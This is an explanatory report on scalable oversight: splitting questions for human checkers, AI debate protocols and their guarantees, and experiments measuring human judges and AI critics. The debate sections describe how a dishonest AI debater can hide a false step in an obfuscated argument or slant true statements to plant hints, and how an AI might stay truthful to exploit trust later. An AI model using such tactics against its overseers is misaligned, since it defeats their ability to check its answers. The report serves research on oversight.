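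Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning is enough to check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them, but questions whether it could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to them. This may not matter to an overseer who only wants to check a finished theorem, but it matters a great deal if the people in the tree are supposed to notice everything that an AI with similar intuitions has noticed. Wei Dai, who took up Zhu's question, guessed that they would have to work out how the AI's intuition operates and then reproduce it. That might take new theory, and Dai thought the resources needed could easily grow much faster than those needed to run the AI.

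Splitting can also prevent people from using knowledge they already have. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes between an overseer who sees the whole problem, or as much of it as they can read in 15 minutes to a day, and one who sees only fragments. Christiano had speculated that a person would probably be safe if they could receive only about 100 million different messages, roughly the number of two-word phrases in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. With so few messages, somebody could write down the person's response to each in advance and replace the person with a list.

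Christiano wanted messages kept this short because a longer one might contain a threat or a misleading argument that turns its reader against the task, and the reader could then pass it on. But a translator who sees a whole sentence uses knowledge they can't put into words, and they have little chance to use it when they see only two words at a time.

Christiano thought that explicit reasoning could replace much of this knowledge. In a game he had played, two people argued about what was in a picture by making simpler and simpler claims, from the animal to its ears to the angle between two lines. At the end, the judge could look at a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter replied that this works only when people can explain the difference they see. Many of us can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how.

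Learning a whole field in fragments is harder still, because later ideas depend on earlier ones. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (MIRI, 2018), Yudkowsky imagines workers who know only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by the evening, and are then replaced. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses calculus to account for how the slope of the error changes. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design.

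The workers could leave notes for their successors, but Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that this helps only if people can write and read the notes in the time they have. A person who reads 250 words a minute would spend ten minutes on 2,500 words of notes, and if that is all the time they have, none is left for the question. Having more predecessors doesn't raise that limit, but they can index their notes so that each worker reads only the page they need.

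A library like this is enough for work that follows rules. Someone who has never heard of calculus can learn in a minute to differentiate x⁵ by moving the power to the front and then lowering it by one, which gives 5x⁴, and can do the same to x⁹. A tree of such people could carry out a very long calculation correctly. But noticing that the calculation is pointless, or inventing a better one, usually takes someone who can hold several of the ideas in mind at once. Yudkowsky adds that good intentions don't help, since people can't object to the purpose of a plan they don't understand.

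Christiano replied that even people with only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about how far mental work can be divided, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would resolve it. Meanwhile, an overseer can look at the notes. If the notes keep getting longer, and the workers can say which instruction they followed but not what it was for, the question probably needs someone who has studied the subject.

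### Someone has to choose the split

A good split helps only if someone can find it. Anchan and Sen describe a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert's split raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while six automated systems for dividing work failed on that task. On almost all the other tasks, asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers beat all six systems, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

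*SquidAgent* (2026) gives one reason why automated splits fail. A plan made by an AI typically records the obvious dependencies between parts, such as the tests needing the code, but leaves out shared choices about names, formats and overall design. A single worker would make these choices along the way, but if two workers make them separately, one may write 4 May as 4/5 and the other may read it as 5 April.

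John Wentworth, who argued that ignorant clients can't commission good work, also thinks people are bad at splitting problems. The main evidence in Wentworth's 2022 essay, a self-described one-sided rant, comes from ordinary companies. Wentworth expects that anyone who has done intellectual work at a company with more than a dozen staff has seen colleagues divide problems badly, even though most were honestly trying to help. An infinitely deep tree of people dividing up problems sounds to Wentworth like an infinite bureaucracy.

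The essay also cites the relay in which programmers had only a few minutes each. One participant told Wentworth that people kept repeating each other's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

Splitting a question into even two parts can lose the best answer. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects a much better contract from a business owner who also knows the law, and has seen the same with product designers who can write code. An engineer who replied to the essay explained that the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, and that a chip problem sometimes disappeared when somebody realised the customer needed something slightly different. A laser specialist who receives only the question about the laser won't find the solution in the algorithm.

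The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought companies were a poor comparison because copies of one AI would have less office politics, and developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Shah had also predicted poor results before anyone played the relay, and would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per person. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought that, if so much depended on them, researchers should already be testing them on people.

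Dai raised a different objection, that economists mostly blame the inefficiency of organisations on people wanting different things, whereas copies of one helpful person would want the same thing. Wentworth answered that startups of about 20 people still had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though those people mostly wanted the same thing.

Everyone in this argument accepts that some problems split well. Wentworth mentions assembly lines, and is more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. But a large project has many subproblems, and just one that nobody can split may stop it. This is a strong argument against relying on splitting for everything, but a weaker one against an overseer who uses splitting where it works and gives the rest to someone with a month to spend on it.

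The overseer can often recognise a bad split by the questions people ask. If the person working out the cost keeps asking about the route, and the person choosing the route keeps asking about the cost, those two parts should be handled together.

### Correct parts, wrong question

Suppose a doctor asks an AI what dose of an antibiotic a patient needs. The AI splits this into questions about the patient's weight, age, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. People answer them all correctly, and the dose is right for a bacterial infection. But the patient has a virus, which antibiotics don't treat.

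None of the leaf questions could have revealed this, because the original question took the bacteria for granted. Asking three people each question wouldn't help either. To the overseer this looks like a success, since every part has an answer and everyone agrees. A layered correction would have to start with the original question, before it is split.

A split can also introduce an assumption that the original question didn't contain. In an example from Saunders, an AI decides what action the user wants it to take by asking what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. Suppose the worker answering the first question is 90% sure that the user cares most about free disk space, but passes on the conclusion without the uncertainty. The second worker then recommends deleting thousands of old photographs. Both have answered their own questions reasonably,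 but neither has considered whether to check with the user first. Christiano would have the second worker ask what to do given that the values are only a best guess, so that it could recommend checking.

An overseer can guard against both problems by showing the original question and the list of leaf questions, without any answers, to someone who knows the subject. That person should try to think of a fact that would make the whole list irrelevant.

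### Could the tree know everything the AI knows?

Christiano's most ambitious reply to these objections relies on a property called universality. Roughly, a tree of people has this property if the people in it together know everything that the AI they supervise knows. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) gives a preliminary definition.

Imagine a judge who hears two forecasts for tomorrow. The tree puts the chance of rain at 70% and the AI puts it at 20%. If the judge still believes 70%, the AI's forecast has added nothing to the tree's. If the judge moves to 60%, the AI seems to know something that the tree has missed. The tree "dominates" the AI if the judge always sticks with the tree:

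E[X | Φ] = E[T(X) | Φ]

Here X is any quantity that can't be infinitely large, T(X) is the tree's estimate of it, and E is what the judge expects. Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the tree's and the AI's estimates, such as that they are 70% and 20%. A method of building trees is universal if, for any AI, it can produce a tree that dominates that AI. Christiano hopes that such a tree would need only a fixed multiple of the AI's computing budget.

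For example, suppose an AI designs a computer with a hidden flaw that would let attackers take it over. If the flaw would work, a universal tree would know about it. But Christiano counts the tree as knowing something only if it gives that answer when asked, so somebody still has to ask. If the doctor asked whether the patient's infection was bacterial, a universal tree could report signs of a virus, but only if the AI had noticed them.

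The definition does not require the people in the tree to share Ramanujan's intuition. In a reply to Dai, Christiano said they could trust an intuition because it has worked before. But an intuition with a good record may be generally right, or it may be right only in the cases that people can check. Dai worried that the second explanation could remain almost as likely as the first. Christiano didn't see where that estimate came from, and thought the second would probably be catastrophic only if the source of the intuition was trying to cause harm. He agreed that an AI might tell the truth for a long time to exploit people's trust later. A universal tree would have to detect this strategy, and the AI's record alone wouldn't reveal it.

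Universality would let splitting handle these questions only if enough people, given enough time, could make sense of any kind of reasoning that works. Christiano considers several kinds. If an AI reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", people can test the rules against the data and then follow the steps. If it simulates every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob, people first have to work out which atoms are Alice. Christiano hopes this would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He worries more about reasoning that works for no reason anyone can give.

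The people would also have to remain reliable while reading each other's messages. Wentworth describes a worker deep in the tree who ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will be passed furthest up the tree, whether or not they are true. Christiano would limit what each person can read, but concedes that people would then lose any knowledge they can use only when they see more. The restricted tree would not be universal from the point of view of someone who still had that knowledge.

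Finally, such a tree would have to be practical to build. The practical versions Christiano suggests would train alongside the AI or use tools for inspecting its internals. He thought none was likely to be universal without further ideas, and he did not prove that any idealised version was. Until someone does, an overseer should assume that an AI may know things that no list of leaf questions will reveal.

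### A test before splitting

Four questions are usually enough to tell whether splitting is worth trying. The table applies them to a count of expense claims, which suits splitting, and to a new theory of a disease, which doesn't.

| What to ask | How many of last year's 5,000 expense claims broke the written limits? | Is this AI's new theory of what causes Alzheimer's disease right? |
|---|---|---|
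| What happens if one part is wrong? | The count is off by one. | One misread experiment could change the verdict. |
| Can a stranger answer each part in the time available? | Yes, with the receipt and the list of limits. | A stranger can check a figure, but not whether an experiment was a fair test. |
| Do the parts depend on each other? | Rarely, though someone may have divided one large bill into two small claims. | Constantly. The weight that one study deserves depends on the others. |
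| Could every part be right and the whole still be wrong? | Only if everyone has the wrong list of limits, which one person can check first. | Yes. A rival theory may fit every study equally well. |

Suppose 100 of the expense claims broke the limits and the checkers misjudge 1% of all claims. They will flag about 99 of the claims that broke the limits and 49 that were fine, so their count will be almost 50% too high. If different people recheck the 148 flagged claims, they should remove nearly all the mistaken flags, as long as they don't misread the limits in the same way as the first checkers.

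For the theory of Alzheimer's disease, people can still divide up the checking of figures and quotations. But someone who knows the field and has time to consider all the evidence together should choose between the theory and its rivals. If the theory depends on ideas that only the AI has, there may be no such person yet, and splitting the question into smaller pieces won't produce one.

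## Having a second AI challenge the answer

An overseer who splits a question still has to find the part that is wrong. In debate, a second AI looks for it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. One AI, the defender, gives an answer and argues for it. Another, the challenger, argues against it, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Developers can reward each AI for winning, so debate can be used to train AIs as well as to check a single answer.

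### Halving a disagreement

Suppose a charity received 1,024 donations last year. The defender says they total £51,300 and the challenger says £51,200. The judge has the full list but has time to look at only one entry.

The defender has to give a total for each half of the list. It gives £25,600 for the first 512 donations and £25,700 for the last 512, and the judge confirms that these add up to £51,300. The challenger has also added up the list and found that the second total is £100 too high, so it disputes that one. The defender then has to split the last 512 donations into two groups of 256, and so on. After ten splits, one donation is left. The defender gives its amount as £150, but the judge looks it up in the list and finds that it was £50.

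Moving the error around doesn't help the defender. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong, because two correct halves would add up to a correct total. If the defender spreads the error evenly over the list, every entry will be about 10p too high, and the challenger can win by disputing any of them. A defender whose total is right can give correct figures at every step, and the last entry will match the list.

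The judge checks ten additions and looks up one number. A list of a million donations would need only ten more additions.

### What a quick judge could settle

Irving and colleagues worked out how far this approach could go in principle. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems they count as quick to solve, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that stays within the same kind of limit, however long it takes.

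For example, suppose a board game allows about 30 moves at every turn, and someone asks whether White can force a win within 20 moves. A complete answer would need a plan for each of about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences of replies by Black. But the judge could have the defender play White and the challenger play Black. If both play perfectly, a single game settles the question, and the judge only has to check that 40 moves were legal and see who won.

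Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game in which one side needs a good move for every reply the other might make. Lechner and colleagues explain that a judge limited to P could settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if longer questions can have proportionately longer debates.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AIs don't, and Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI will ever solve the hardest cases of such problems, because it would still be a physical computer. When the players are imperfect, the stronger one may win from a losing position, and a judge who sees only the game can't tell. The donations example avoids this problem because both AIs can do the addition.

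### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious problem, which they had found in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could split a false argument into so many plausible steps that the honest debater, who knew the conclusion was false, couldn't say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in the experiments, and think AIs trained through debate might come to use them in some settings.

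In the standard example, a defender claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime. It splits all the smaller numbers (except 1) into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The challenger disputes one range, the defender splits that range into ten, and they continue until only one number is left, which the judge can test with a single division.

Both AIs may know that the claim is false. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 3 and 5. A refined version of the test works quickly on numbers with thousands of digits, but it doesn't produce the factors either.

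To win the debate, the challenger has to pick the range that contains a factor. If the number is the product of two huge primes, the challenger can only guess. The judge then tests a number that isn't a factor, and the defender wins. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the trick works as long as neither AI can factor the number.

In this case a judge who understood the test could ignore the ranges, but most subjects have no such test. The judge also can't let the challenger win just by claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest challenger could say that about any correct argument.

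Training would also suffer, because it would reward the defender for hiding false claims. If the defender splits each claim into ten at each of three levels, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. If only one of them is false, a challenger that guesses will find it in about one debate in 1,000, and the defender will win the rest.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to have the defender write out the entire argument at once instead of splitting it gradually. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed this in 2024 as doubly-efficient debate, in which each step must be one that a person could judge. The challenger reads through the steps and picks one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The defender can't hide a flaw out of the challenger's reach, because the challenger can check every step.

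A defender couldn't prove by division that a 2,000-digit number is prime, because it couldn't write out every division the proof would require.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* explains how the method handles steps that may depend on varying opinions, such as whether readers would find a letter rude. The defender states the probability that a person would say yes. Both AIs then contribute to a random number, so neither can control it, and the number decides whether the argument continues with a yes or a no. If the challenger thinks the probability is wrong, the judge collects a large sample of opinions to settle the dispute. The sample size depends on how much small errors affect the final answer, not directly on the length of the argument, but the constants in the proof would typically require millions of opinions.

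The main drawback is how much the AI has to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI submitting a change to a large program would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The original form of debate avoids this by going into detail only where the AIs disagree.

### Putting odds on each part

Brown-Cohen and colleagues next introduced prover-estimator debate, which brings back the gradual splitting but gives the challenger an easier job. The challenger (the "estimator") only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and the defender (the "prover") has to say where those estimates are wrong.

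1. The defender answers a question yes or no, and the challenger gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw from that probability then produces a yes or a no, and the defender gets a small reward if this matches its answer.
2. The defender says whether the challenger's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also lists some smaller claims that would settle the question.
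3. The challenger gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they are related. It might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each smaller claim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns the marks into an answer to the larger question. The defender gains points if the result differs from the challenger's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses points if it differs in the opposite direction. The challenger's score is the reverse.
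5. The defender picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round a person judges the chosen claim, and that judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose the challenger first says that a claim is 90% likely, and the defender says this is too high. If the challenger's probabilities for the smaller claims then imply only 50%, the defender gains 0.4 of the stake on average. It would have lost the same amount by saying the estimate was too low.

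Suppose the defender presents a false argument made of ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The challenger can say so and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The defender then picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges the claim. The defender gains 0.1 of the stake if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 of the stake if it is false. On average, the defender gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

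Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar holds in general. Whatever strategy the defender uses, some challenger with only moderately more computing power can give probabilities that the defender can't reliably tell apart from the truth. They start with a challenger that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, then adjust the probabilities to remove any pattern the defender could exploit. They show that a limited number of adjustments is enough.

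Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good challenger exists, but training would still have to find one. The resources required also rise steeply with the number of claims the defender lists at once, with a multiplying factor of 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

An overseer can use this idea without training anything, by asking a second AI in separate sessions how likely the whole argument is to be right and how likely each step is. If it says 90% for the whole argument and 90% for each of 20 necessary steps, those estimates are consistent only if the mistakes would all occur together. If the mistakes were independent, the estimate for the whole argument should be about 12%.

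### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The defender also needs some protection, because a challenger could give low probabilities to true claims. Here the guarantee depends on how well the argument tolerates errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each of the smaller claims has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

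This has to hold however the errors are related. An argument is stable if ρ is small.

For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the defender concludes that most studies support it. This conclusion fails only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. If 15 chosen at random are wrong, each of the 60 has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

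| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the drug, so most do. | 15 of the 60 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug, so most do. | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof are right, so the theorem is true. | 1 of the 100 | 100 |

Completeness guarantees that an honest defender can win on average against any challenger, no matter how powerful, if the argument is stable and the defender can answer every smaller claim correctly. A challenger that is badly wrong about the whole question must either contradict itself when it estimates the smaller claims or be wrong about at least one of them as well. If it contradicts itself, the defender will gain from the contradiction. Otherwise, with a ρ of 4, an error of 100 percentage points about the whole requires an error of at least 25 points about one of the parts, then at least 6.25 points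 at the next level. The stakes rise fourfold each round to compensate for the smaller minimum error, and eventually a person judges the claim.

Soundness, the guarantee against dishonest defenders, limits the defender's average score against a good challenger. It doesn't require stability. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of three, a defender who is always right can expect a score of at least 1/256. A defender who is right 80% of the time can expect at most 80% of 1/256, plus a margin that shrinks as the challenger uses more computing power. Developers could therefore use the average score to tell whether training had worked. But a good average over many questions doesn't show that any particular answer is right.

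### Why some valid arguments lose

Suppose a defender presents a valid proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest challenger claims that exactly one step is false, which would invalidate the proof. It also claims not to know which one, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The defender knows that every step is right, but when it picks one and a person confirms that step, the defender gains only 1% of the stake.

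An honest challenger would give the same probabilities for a false proof with one well-hidden flaw as for the valid proof. Since neither AI can find the flaw, the two debates look alike, and rules that let the valid proof win would let the false one win too. Prover-estimator debate rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a valid proof safer than accepting a false one, and it probably is, but an overseer who needs the answer still doesn't get it.

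The defender can look for a better argument, and it needs only one that is stable. If it has written a program, it might supply many overlapping tests instead of arguing that every line is right. The case for the program could then hold even if some of the tests turned out to be poor. Debate would train the defender to look for such arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future method might require Lean proofs for mathematics and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Neither approach would suit a legal argument whose steps are all necessary but informal.

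The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a step is false given the answers to the other steps. The corrected one uses the chance that each step is false on its own, which can differ greatly. In the dishonest challenger's story about the proof, each step has a 1% chance of being false, but anyone who learned that the other 99 were true would know that the remaining one was false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors. The acknowledgements also credit the proof checker Lean with showing that Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof was incomplete.

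### Challenging claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method. The defender lists the smaller claims in its argument and says which are true. The challenger then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case the defender loses immediately, or picks one of the claims for the next round.

If the defender says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, the challenger points out that one mistake would reverse the conclusion. If the defender says that 60 of 90 do, the challenger picks one of those 60 claims at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong, so the challenger has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. For other kinds of argument, the challenger can use a standard optimisation technique to work out how often to pick each claim.

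The challenger doesn't have to know where the flaw is, so the defender gains nothing by obfuscating. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, and 300 debates would find one about 99% of the time. If every claim split into 90 others, the full argument would have 729,000 claims at the lowest level, and a person would have to judge only 300 of them.

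This method also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, since they hold for each question and not just on average. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger's best strategy depends on what the defender does, whereas with this method each AI does best by being honest and following the rules, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no method can do substantially better if people's judgments are a "black box", meaning the method can ask for judgments but can't assume anything about how they relate to each other. At depth d, finding a flawed claim then takes a number of judgments that grows in proportion to ρ^d. This limit is on the number of questions people must answer, so faster algorithms can't get around it. To do better on delicate arguments, a method would have to use some known pattern in how people judge.

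### Judges who make mistakes

The calculation above assumes that people always judge the final claims correctly. If a person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and a single rejection defeats the defender, a completely true argument has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 debates.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study this trade-off in a simpler setting, where one AI defends a claim and a person checks it. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

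One example is checking a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The checker adds up some randomly chosen columns of the answer and compares the sum with a short calculation from the original matrices. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, so it passes five checks at most about 3% of the time. If the person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct product passes all five about 95% of the time. With 20 checks, a wrong product would pass roughly once in a million times, but the person would reject about 18% of correct ones. A person who gets only 90% of the checks right would reject 41% of correct products after five checks, and would also accept slightly more wrong ones.

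Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human effort, five of these checks are reliable enough, while multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort is not. They tested their approach only with AIs in both roles. Answers that the checking model accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not others.

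Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI replies. Clarifying questions don't count, though the answers can help the person choose later checks.

### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Most of the theory is about whether a winning strategy exists. One can exist without anyone knowing how to play it, just as White may have a forced win in a board game that nobody has worked out. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues examined whether the debaters could learn a winning strategy from the judge's verdicts, and found that sometimes they can't.

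In this model, the debaters don't know what standard the judge uses and never see the correct answers. After each debate, they learn only whether the transcript convinced the judge. From that verdict alone, a defender who loses can't tell whether it gave the wrong answer or defended the right one badly.

Lechner and colleagues describe cases in which two opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, but two cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperative challenger raises objections because they would help settle the question, even when they won't win the debate. This is awkward for debate, because its safety argument depends on the challenger trying to win.

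Wrong verdicts in debate can do more damage than wrong labels in ordinary training. If people label examples for an AI and get 1% of the labels wrong, some methods eventually bring the AI's own error rate down to about 1%. In debate, on some subjects, an AI that would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge can make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. The AI's error rate may therefore stay many times higher than the judge's. These are worst cases, and Lechner and colleagues don't estimate how common they are.

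### True statements with a slant

Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the correct answer is yes. The defender supports it with six sound studies, all of which used one company's expensive version. The challenger has no false claim to attack. The doctor reaches the right verdict, but may also come to prefer the expensive version, even though the question wasn't about which version to use.

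*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September 2026, measures how much freedom of this kind doubly-efficient debate leaves. The defender's probabilities only have to be accurate within some tolerance. If the true figure is 70% and the judge would accept anything from 68% to 72%, the defender can say 71% to hint at one thing and 69% to hint at another. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and doubling the size of the shifts roughly quadruples the total, until the transcript contains everything there was to hint at. Small shifts hardly affect the defender's chance of winning.

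The proposed remedy is to have the challenger check reports together across several rounds as well as individually, since several small errors in the same direction are easier to detect than one. This makes more work for the judge and only reduces the problem. The calculations concern information in the transcript and don't show whether people would notice or believe the hints. An overseer who has accepted a verdict can still ask the challenger which true and relevant facts the defender left out.

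### A 940-page proof and its critics

A well-known case of AI criticism from November 2026 involved a human-written proof. Alessandro Masullo had spent about 12 years on a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's conjecture to a large family of related functions. According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), he began it as a graduate student at Stanford under Brian Conrad. Conrad and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, had planned to invite Masullo to Stanford for a year and announce the proof only after enough experts had checked it.

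Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft on 20 November, the same day Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof. Torres reports that Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. He said that these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

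According to the mathematician John Baez's summary of the reports, one key calculation might be wrong and another inference failed. The part meant to reach the final conclusion contained only placeholder text. Masullo said the draft was nowhere near ready to circulate and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

This is encouraging evidence that AI critics can direct people to specific faults in a very long argument within hours. But the test was easy in one respect, because the draft had many errors and a critic needed to find only some of them. We can't tell from it how many errors the models missed, or how many of their complaints were mistaken. It also wasn't a full debate, since no second AI defended the draft.

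The hypothesis may be true even if Masullo's proof never works, and Alpöge's release includes a Lean proof of the hypothesis for one important family of functions. Debates over whether the hypothesis is true and whether Masullo's proof is valid could therefore have different winners, so the judge has to decide beforehand which question the AIs are debating.

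## Measuring whether human judges can tell right answers from wrong

A debate ends with a person deciding which AI is right, and most other procedures that can't use a proof checker also rely on human judgment. If that person is wrong half the time, the rest of the procedure hardly matters. Measuring a judge's accuracy normally requires an answer key, which overseers don't have for new questions. Researchers therefore test judges on questions that someone else can answer, or put mistakes into real answers and see whether the judges find them.

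### Experts who stay away until the end

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching. It needs an AI whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the AI without the experts' help, and stops when its members are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then mark the results. In Cotra's medical example, non-clinicians would settle on a way of getting advice from the language model, and doctors would check how much of that advice was good. The test measures both how well the non-experts did and whether their confidence was justified.

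Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, simplified by using an answer key instead of experts. They hired ten people. Five answered difficult exam questions on specialised subjects. The other five had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI model and another 100 alone. Every question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

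| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The AI alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the AI | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, even though the AI was unreliable and nobody had trained them to use it. They worked out some useful tactics. Several asked about each option separately, in a new conversation each time, so that the AI's earlier answers couldn't influence its later ones. Others asked for definitions before mentioning the question. People working on the stories asked for quotations, which they could look up in the text.

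More worryingly, the AI's help raised the judges' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly above their actual accuracy. The group was almost certain of its combined answer to 84 of the 100 questions, but about one in five of those answers was wrong. An overseer who accepted only those answers would still have accepted many mistakes.

The results in the table also leave out one person from each of the two groups of five. Working alone, these two people scored 84% and 89%, better than the AI, so they didn't fit the design. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such people makes it harder to notice when the AI's help is useless. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't be told. This probably didn't matter much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of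 the work.

### Putting mistakes into real answers

Jan Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that sandwiching works only where there are experts we can trust. He recommends a more general test, in which researchers take answers that an AI has given to real users and add a flaw to a random half of them. The researchers need to know only that the altered answers are worse, not whether the originals were perfect. Each judge sees only one version of an answer and looks for an added flaw. Some judges work alone, and others use whatever help the researchers want to test.

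In a hypothetical example, a pension company wants to know whether an AI critic would help its staff check what its chatbot tells customers. It collects 400 answers and alters 200 of them, for instance by changing the age at which someone can withdraw money. One group of staff checks 100 altered and 100 unaltered answers alone, and another group checks the rest with the critic's help.

| Invented results | Staff alone | Staff with the critic |
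|---|---|---|
| Altered answers in which staff named the flaw | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Unaltered answers that staff rejected | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Staff have to name the flaw because otherwise someone who rejected every answer would get full marks on the altered ones. With the critic, staff find twice as many flaws, but they also reject twice as many unaltered answers.

Suppose that 50 of the next 1,000 real answers contain a flaw like these. Staff working alone would catch 15 of them and reject 95 good answers. With the critic, they would catch 30 and reject 190 good answers. The share of approved answers that are wrong would fall from 3.9% to 2.6%, a much smaller improvement than "twice as many flaws found" suggests. The critic may still be worthwhile if a wrong answer could cost a customer their savings.

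The company should also have someone check the unaltered answers that staff rejected. The chatbot may have made real mistakes in some of them, and staff were right to reject those.

When Leike presented the idea, an audience member objected that judges might detect the editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. An AI assistant might be particularly good at spotting them, especially if another AI had planted the flaws. One precaution is to make harmless changes to the other answers, such as rewording a sentence in each, so that every answer has been edited.

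### Do AI critics help people find flaws?

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people could find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. One such summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but omits that the kingdom is in a video game. Each text had three summaries: one by an AI, one by a person doing their best, and one by the same person with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to find. People criticised the summaries alone or with a list of eight criticisms from an AI.

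People working alone found 27% of the deliberate flaws, and people with the AI's list of criticisms found 45%, still less than half. The list didn't seem to make them accept bad criticisms. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had the list and 73% when they didn't.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as the models became more capable. A critic may therefore have some information about a flaw that it doesn't give the judge.

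Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues ran a similar test on computer programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). OpenAI's contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. They could test their bugs on an AI critic, and were asked to choose ones that it missed at least one time in three. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

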